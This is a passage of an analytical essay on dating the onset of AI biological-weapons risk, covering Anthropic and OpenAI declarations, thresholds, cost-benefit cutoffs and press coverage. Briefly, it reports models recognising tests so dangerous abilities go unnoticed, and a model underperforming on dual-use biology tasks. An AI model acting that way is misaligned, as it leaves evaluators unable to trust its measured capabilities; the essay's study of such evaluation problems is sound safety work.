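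This criticism is fair, although Anthropic did have a problem to fix, because a threshold that ordinary productivity gains can cross does not identify dangerous models. Anthropic also said publicly in April that the wording did not match its intentions. But it had written that wording only two months earlier, and replaced it after finding that its models could meet the threshold. Outsiders have little reason to expect the new version to last if a future model meets it too.

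Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the revised CB-2. The model produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch. In an exercise that gave evidence against this conclusion, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to defend crops against an engineered disease. Teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists' work, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

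Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. That is close to what CB-2 describes, though the exercise was small, concerned defence and did not involve world-leading weapons specialists. Anthropic believed the model had not reached CB-2 but restricted access to advanced dual-use biology anyway, as it had with Mythos 5. It had taken a similar precaution with Opus 4 in 2025, but at that time it had said it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold.

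The evidence behind the CB-2 decision is thin in places. Only three experts rated Mythos 5.1 on chemistry, and they disagreed widely. One automated test, which asks a model to design RNA sequences, may understate what a model can do because Anthropic limits each attempt to a million tokens, the units of text that models process. That many tokens cost at most $50 at Anthropic's June price for Mythos 5, and CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that could spend far more. The system card has a section on outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research but none on outside testing for chemical and biological weapons.

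By November, the main question about a new model was whether it had crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not, but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

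Mowshowitz compared these gradual gains to water slowly heating around a frog, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would identify in advance which model would cross the threshold. OpenAI had given the same problem as its reason for acting on ChatGPT Agent.

### Would intermediate warning levels help?

One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. The argument is that a company would need evidence covering the whole process of making a weapon, most of which it can't ethically test, to show that a model has crossed CB-2, but needs only one step that the model does badly to conclude that it hasn't. Honest testers will therefore tend to conclude that a model has not crossed, even as the remaining obstacles disappear.

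A warning level would instead depend on something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would decide in advance which result triggers which protection. It could set separate levels for knowledge and practical work, since models have helped much more with knowledge.

Anthropic published scores that it considers notable, but did not say what it would do if a model reached them. If it had promised extra protections once PhD biologists using a model averaged fewer than five critical failures in the virology protocol trial, Mythos Preview (4.3) would have triggered them, but Opus 4.5 (5.6) and Opus 4.6 (6.6) would not. Outsiders could have checked the decision without anyone having to establish that Mythos Preview could help make a weapon.

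If Anthropic had set the cutoff at six failures, Opus 4.5 would have triggered the protections and the newer Opus 4.6 would not. But each group had only about ten people, and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their work over an extra day, so the difference may mean very little. A company could deal with this uncertainty by keeping the protections on later models until it had good evidence that they were less dangerous.

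Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are already a form of intermediate level, but Google rewrote its policy within about three months of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaching one. Intermediate levels would make it harder for a company to dismiss partial evidence, but only if the company did not change them when its models reached them.

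## Which date can a precautionary declaration mark?

A person who says that AI became a serious biological risk in 2025 could have any of five events in mind:

| What "onset" could mean | When it happened |
|---|---|
| A model inside a company first has the ability to help a novice | Unknown |
| The public can first get that help, despite any safeguards | Unknown |
| A developer can no longer rule out that its model has the ability | May 2025 for Anthropic, July 2025 for OpenAI |
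| A developer affirms that its model has the ability | September 2026 for Anthropic, with hedges; apparently not yet for OpenAI |
| Someone first uses a model to cause mass-casualty harm | No publicly known case |

The two unknown dates matter most for judging the danger. A company's staff may work with a model for weeks or months before releasing it, so the ability can exist well before the public hears of the model. After the release, the public may not get access to the ability for years if the safeguards hold, or may get it immediately through a jailbreak or a downloadable model.

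The events could also happen in a different order from the one in the table. If a developer runs no tests, someone could use its model to cause harm before the developer has asked whether the model is dangerous.

The 2025 declarations roughly mark when each company would no longer rule out that its models could help make biological weapons. Anthropic chose ASL-3 before it had the test results, so its date reflects its release schedule more than any discovery. OpenAI had said since February that its models were on the cusp of the High threshold, so its doubts began well before July.

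### How much doubt justifies protection?

A company can have good reason to protect a model that is probably harmless. Suppose the protections cost C, and leaving a model unprotected after it has crossed the threshold would cause an average loss of L. If the probability that the model has crossed is p, the expected loss without protections is p × L. Protecting the model is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If L is fifty times C, the company should protect the model at any probability above 2%.

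By this rule, a company that is 97% sure its model is harmless should still protect it, and can truthfully say it cannot rule out the danger. A company that is 90% sure its model is dangerous could say the same. Outsiders who hear only this statement learn that the company's estimate of the danger is above its cutoff, but not by how much.

L is far smaller than the cost of a pandemic, because most unprotected models that had crossed the threshold would not lead to one. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and leaving such a model unprotected would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. L is then $1 billion, and protections costing $20 million are worth having if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%. These figures are illustrative, and neither company appears to have published its own.

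Jared Kaplan gave the same argument without numbers when he told Perrigo that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was unsure whether it could rule out the risk. He thought biology was a special case because most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

The rule's 2% cutoff applies only if the protections work perfectly. If they would prevent only half of the loss, the cutoff doubles to 4%. If they would prevent none of it, they aren't worth adding, and the company has to consider whether to release the model at all.

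The cost of protection, C, includes computing, staff time and the annoyance of users whose harmless questions get blocked. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only a moderate amount of computing to normal operations. It also reported that the version it launched blocked significantly fewer harmless requests than the research version. C had therefore fallen before the declaration, so protection made sense at a lower level of doubt.

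A fall in C can bring a declaration forward even if the models are the same. If a company's estimate of p for its best model is 0.5% in January and doubles every three months, a company with a cutoff of 2% makes its declaration in July. If its engineers halve the cost of the safeguards, the cutoff falls to 1% and the company makes its declaration in April. The danger is the same in both cases, so the date of the declaration doesn't show when the danger arose. For the same reason, the order in which companies made their declarations doesn't show whose model was more dangerous.

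If L is a thousand times C, the company should act at a probability of 0.1%, and it is hard to see how any test could lower the probability for a capable model below that. The company would then protect every model it released. That might be the right policy, but its declarations would reveal almost nothing about what the models could do. Anthropic avoids this in practice, since it cleared Sonnet 3.7, but its standard, that a model be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, does not specify the cutoff.

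Acting early also has drawbacks beyond the expense to a company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Entrenchment is a small problem for a company that can switch off a classifier next month, and a much larger one for a legislature. A company's decision to take precautions is therefore a poor guide to when a government should pass a law.

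### An interval instead of a date

If a precautionary declaration can't show when a model first crossed the threshold for helping novices, two of Anthropic's other judgements might narrow down the date. In February 2025, the company concluded that Sonnet 3.7, then its leading model, was below the threshold. On 1 September 2026, it published its judgement that Mythos 5.1 was above it. If both judgements are right, an Anthropic model first crossed the threshold in the 18 months between them.

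Opus 4 came out three months into that interval. If the crossing was equally likely at any point in the interval, there was about a one-in-six chance that it had already happened. The real chance could be higher, because Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 in the planning trial, or lower, because novices gained little in the laboratory from the models of mid-2025. Taking one in six as a starting point, Opus 4 was probably below the threshold, but the chance that it was above was far higher than a cutoff of 2%. Anthropic could therefore have been right to protect the model even though the protection was most likely unnecessary.

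The interval depends on the tests being valid, and it moves in different ways depending on how they fail:

| If Anthropic's tests | Earliest date for the crossing | Latest date for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Are valid | February 2025 | September 2026 |
| Miss dangerous ability | Before February 2025, perhaps 2024 | September 2026 |
| Overstate dangerous ability | February 2025 | None; it may not have happened yet |
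| Make both errors | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose first that the tests fail to detect some of what a model can do. The company's clearance of Sonnet 3.7 is then unreliable, and the interval has to start with an older model that was too weak to cause concern. Ho and Berg note that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did not meet even the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk. Starting there makes the interval 30 months long. If Brent and McKelvey are right that models from 2024 already raised the risk, and if the extra help was large enough to count as significant, then models had crossed the threshold before Anthropic or OpenAI declared anything.

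Tests can miss a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recognising tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, even a version of the model without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks, though the company did not think this affected its conclusions.

If the tests overstate ability, the verdict on Mythos 5.1 is unreliable and the interval has no established end. A model can score too high by finding answers online, as OpenAI discovered with o3, or because a written exercise leaves out the laboratory work.

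A single test can err in both directions. Anthropic says the automatic grading of its DNA-screening task may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk.

The start of the interval seems better supported than the end. Novices in the laboratory trial had access to models stronger than Sonnet 3.7 and still gained little, which fits Anthropic's view that Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold. No comparable evidence supports the verdict on Mythos 5.1. As late as July 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having the ability without concluding that it did. If Anthropic's firmer wording in September was only less careful drafting, the interval has no established end.

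Anthropic also replaced CBRN-3 with the slightly stricter CB-1 during those 18 months, but the same interval applies to both, because any model that meets CB-1 also meets CBRN-3.

For novel weapons, a change of wording made a bigger difference. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the CB-2 threshold had already been crossed if its old definition is read literally. Anthropic says the threshold still hasn't been crossed under the revised definition.

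The interval is also based only on Anthropic's models. If Mythos 5.1 had the ability by September 2026, at least one model had it by then, so the end of the interval holds for the whole industry. But the start applies only to Anthropic, because another developer's model could have gained the ability before February 2025, while Anthropic's models still lacked it.

One company's models don't all cross the threshold at the same time. In June 2026, a year after the Opus 4 declaration, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less powerful models. It thought the model would give "limited" help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

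### Why there may be no date to find

All of this assumes that the crossing happened at a particular time. A town becomes a city on a particular day only if the law sets a population figure, and no comparable figure defines "significant" or "meaningful" help.

The same results from Anthropic's planning trial give different dates for the threshold, depending on which figure defines "significant." On the rubric Anthropic used in May 2025, people using Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as the control group, and people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. If "significant" means 1.5 times the control group's score, models crossed the threshold by February 2025. If it means twice, they crossed it in May. If it means 2.8 times, Anthropic's lower cutoff, they crossed it after May.

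The answer also depends on who is using the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables beginners. Models could significantly help a graduate student a year or more before they could significantly help a physics graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory.

A model's usefulness can change after its release. A model that was below the threshold at launch could cross it months later, when someone connects it to a better tool, without any company releasing anything new that day.

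How fast the risk is rising may be more useful to know than when it began. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 over two years, the risk would grow tenfold without having begun on any particular day.

### What companies gain and lose by declaring

A company deciding whether to declare would pay nearly all of C, the cost of the safeguards, but would suffer only part of L, the harm from a pandemic. Suppose its share of L, in lawsuits, lost business and damage to its reputation, is a tenth. If it looked only at its own interests, its cutoff would be ten times as high as society's, 20% instead of 2%, and it would declare much too late.

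Anthropic faced commercial pressure in May 2025. Perrigo reported that Claude earned more than $2 billion a year and competed directly with ChatGPT, and that Anthropic had tried to keep the new safeguards from making Claude less useful than its rivals. Kaplan said the company was trying to block only "the most pernicious" misuses, not every possible one. Users have complained about later safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that would be routed from Fable 5 to an older model "sometimes comically" broad.

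Publicity and reputation, by contrast, lower the cutoff. A warning that a product may be powerful enough to be dangerous also advertises its power, and a company that takes visible precautions may win the trust of customers, regulators and prospective staff. If these benefits are worth half of C to the company, its cutoff falls from 20% to 10%. If they are worth more than C, it gains by declaring even if the model is harmless.

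OpenAI did gain some goodwill. Teran called its approach to ChatGPT Agent "industry-leading" and recommended it to other developers. But both companies attached disclaimers to their declarations. If publicity had been the main motive, one might expect them to have claimed more than their evidence supported. The best objection to this defence is that the declarations made alarming headlines anyway, so the companies lost little by adding the disclaimers.

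The legal incentives are harder to weigh. If someone misused a model, a company that had declared early could show that it had taken care. But if it had affirmed the danger, it would also have created a record that it knew its product could help people make weapons. Saying "We cannot rule it out" gives a company most of the legal benefit while admitting less. Neither company has published anything to suggest that lawyers chose its wording.

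In 2025, neither company was required to make its declaration. Perrigo pointed out that the companies' safety policies were voluntary, and that Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no penalty for breaking its policy, except perhaps damage to its reputation. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a formal framework for complying with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Declarations made under such rules may follow a different schedule from voluntary ones, which is another reason not to treat the date of either kind as a measurement.

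Anthropic argues that its policy gives it a commercial reason to build protections. Because it has promised not to release a dangerous model without adequate ones, it has to build them in time or lose customers. The argument is sound as long as the company really would hold a model back. The Opus 4 launch didn't test this, since the protections were ready.

A developer that lets people download its models can't add a classifier after release, so protecting the public may mean not releasing the model. If that would mean a loss equal to a quarter of L, the cutoff is 25%, even for a developer that cares about all of society's loss. A company with hosted models and a developer of open ones could therefore agree that a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and only the first would have reason to act. L is probably larger for an open model, because nobody can recall it, and this lowers the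 cutoff. But L would have to be more than twelve times as large to bring the cutoff down to 2%.

### How others have read the declarations

Many people learned of the declarations from headlines, some of which presented an uncertain capability as a finding. Nolan reported OpenAI's caveat twice, through two members of its staff, but the article's headline stated that ChatGPT Agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". The article also said the High label means that the model can give novices meaningful assistance. That is how the label is defined, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

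The same article contains the closest thing to an onset date that anyone at either company offered in 2025. Boaz Barak wrote that some people think models only provide information a search could find, and that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He was dating when models became more useful than a search engine. He also said OpenAI could not be sure its model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, so his statement does not date that ability, though a reader could easily think it does.

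Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is more careful in its first sentence, which says only that the model "might raise" the risk. It also quotes the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Near the top of its report, NBC DFW, a Texas broadcaster, included Anthropic's qualification that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark for tighter controls.

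Specialists mostly kept the qualifications too. Teran treated the declaration as an example of good practice rather than the date the danger arrived, noting that OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. Teran wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months.

Anthropic's terms have confused people who follow the subject closely, understandably, because the ASL-3 label describes the protections rather than the model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Opus 4 as reaching ASL-3 before giving the company's caveat. One commenter was unsure how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

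The most authoritative reading, which gets the main point right, is by Bengio and colleagues, whose report had an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that several companies added safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop weapons. They quote OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence", and they date the precautions to 2025 without suggesting that the ability to help novices dates from that year.

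Even so, a few details make the evidence look stronger or neater than it was:

- The report's list of key developments puts the safeguards after the testing, although Anthropic had decided on ASL-3 before it had tested Opus 4.
- It describes Anthropic's planning trial as a "real-world uplift study", although the participants only wrote plans.
- Its summary of Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think leaves out Google's later conclusion that the model had not reached the critical level, which the company had published three months earlier.

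The most serious misreading is to treat Anthropic's cases as actual use of AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic described its five biological cases as part of the activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept the uncertainty, referring to research that "could potentially aid" weapons development. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had not claimed that any of these scientists was making a weapon, so the cases don't place the first known use of AI in a biological weapons effort in 2026 or earlier.

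### Dangerous abilities or general intelligence?

The company policies and most of the writers discussed here focus on a particular hazardous ability. Such an ability could arrive much earlier than systems that match or exceed people at nearly everything, which discussions of when AI becomes dangerous often focus on. Bengio and colleagues give a good reason for this approach when they call AI abilities "jagged", meaning that the leading systems can do some very difficult tasks and still fail at simpler ones. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, although several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make a weapon.

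Barak also dates the risk by what models can do in biology, as do Brent and McKelvey. They disagree about the models of 2024, but neither argument requires AI to be generally intelligent for the risk to be serious.

According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts argue that a model's abilities aren't yet a danger in the world because physical obstacles remain. On this view, the important date is when those obstacles are overcome, which can't be determined from a model's test scores. This is a strong argument against treating either declaration as the start of serious risk, but a weaker one for ignoring hazardous abilities, since help with planning alone can raise the overall chance of success.

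Another objection is that the declarations concern the wrong kind of AI. Ho and Berg suggest that language models may mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological structures may do more to increase the worst possible harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. Neither company's 2025 declaration marks a date in the development of these tools. General-purpose agents can now operate some of them for users who lack the skill, so what a novice can do may depend on a combination of agent and tool that no single developer has tested.

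Hazardous and general ability are harder to separate in practice than the company policies imply. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the threshold for known weapons largely because of the model's general capability, so it used general ability to judge when a hazardous ability had arrived.
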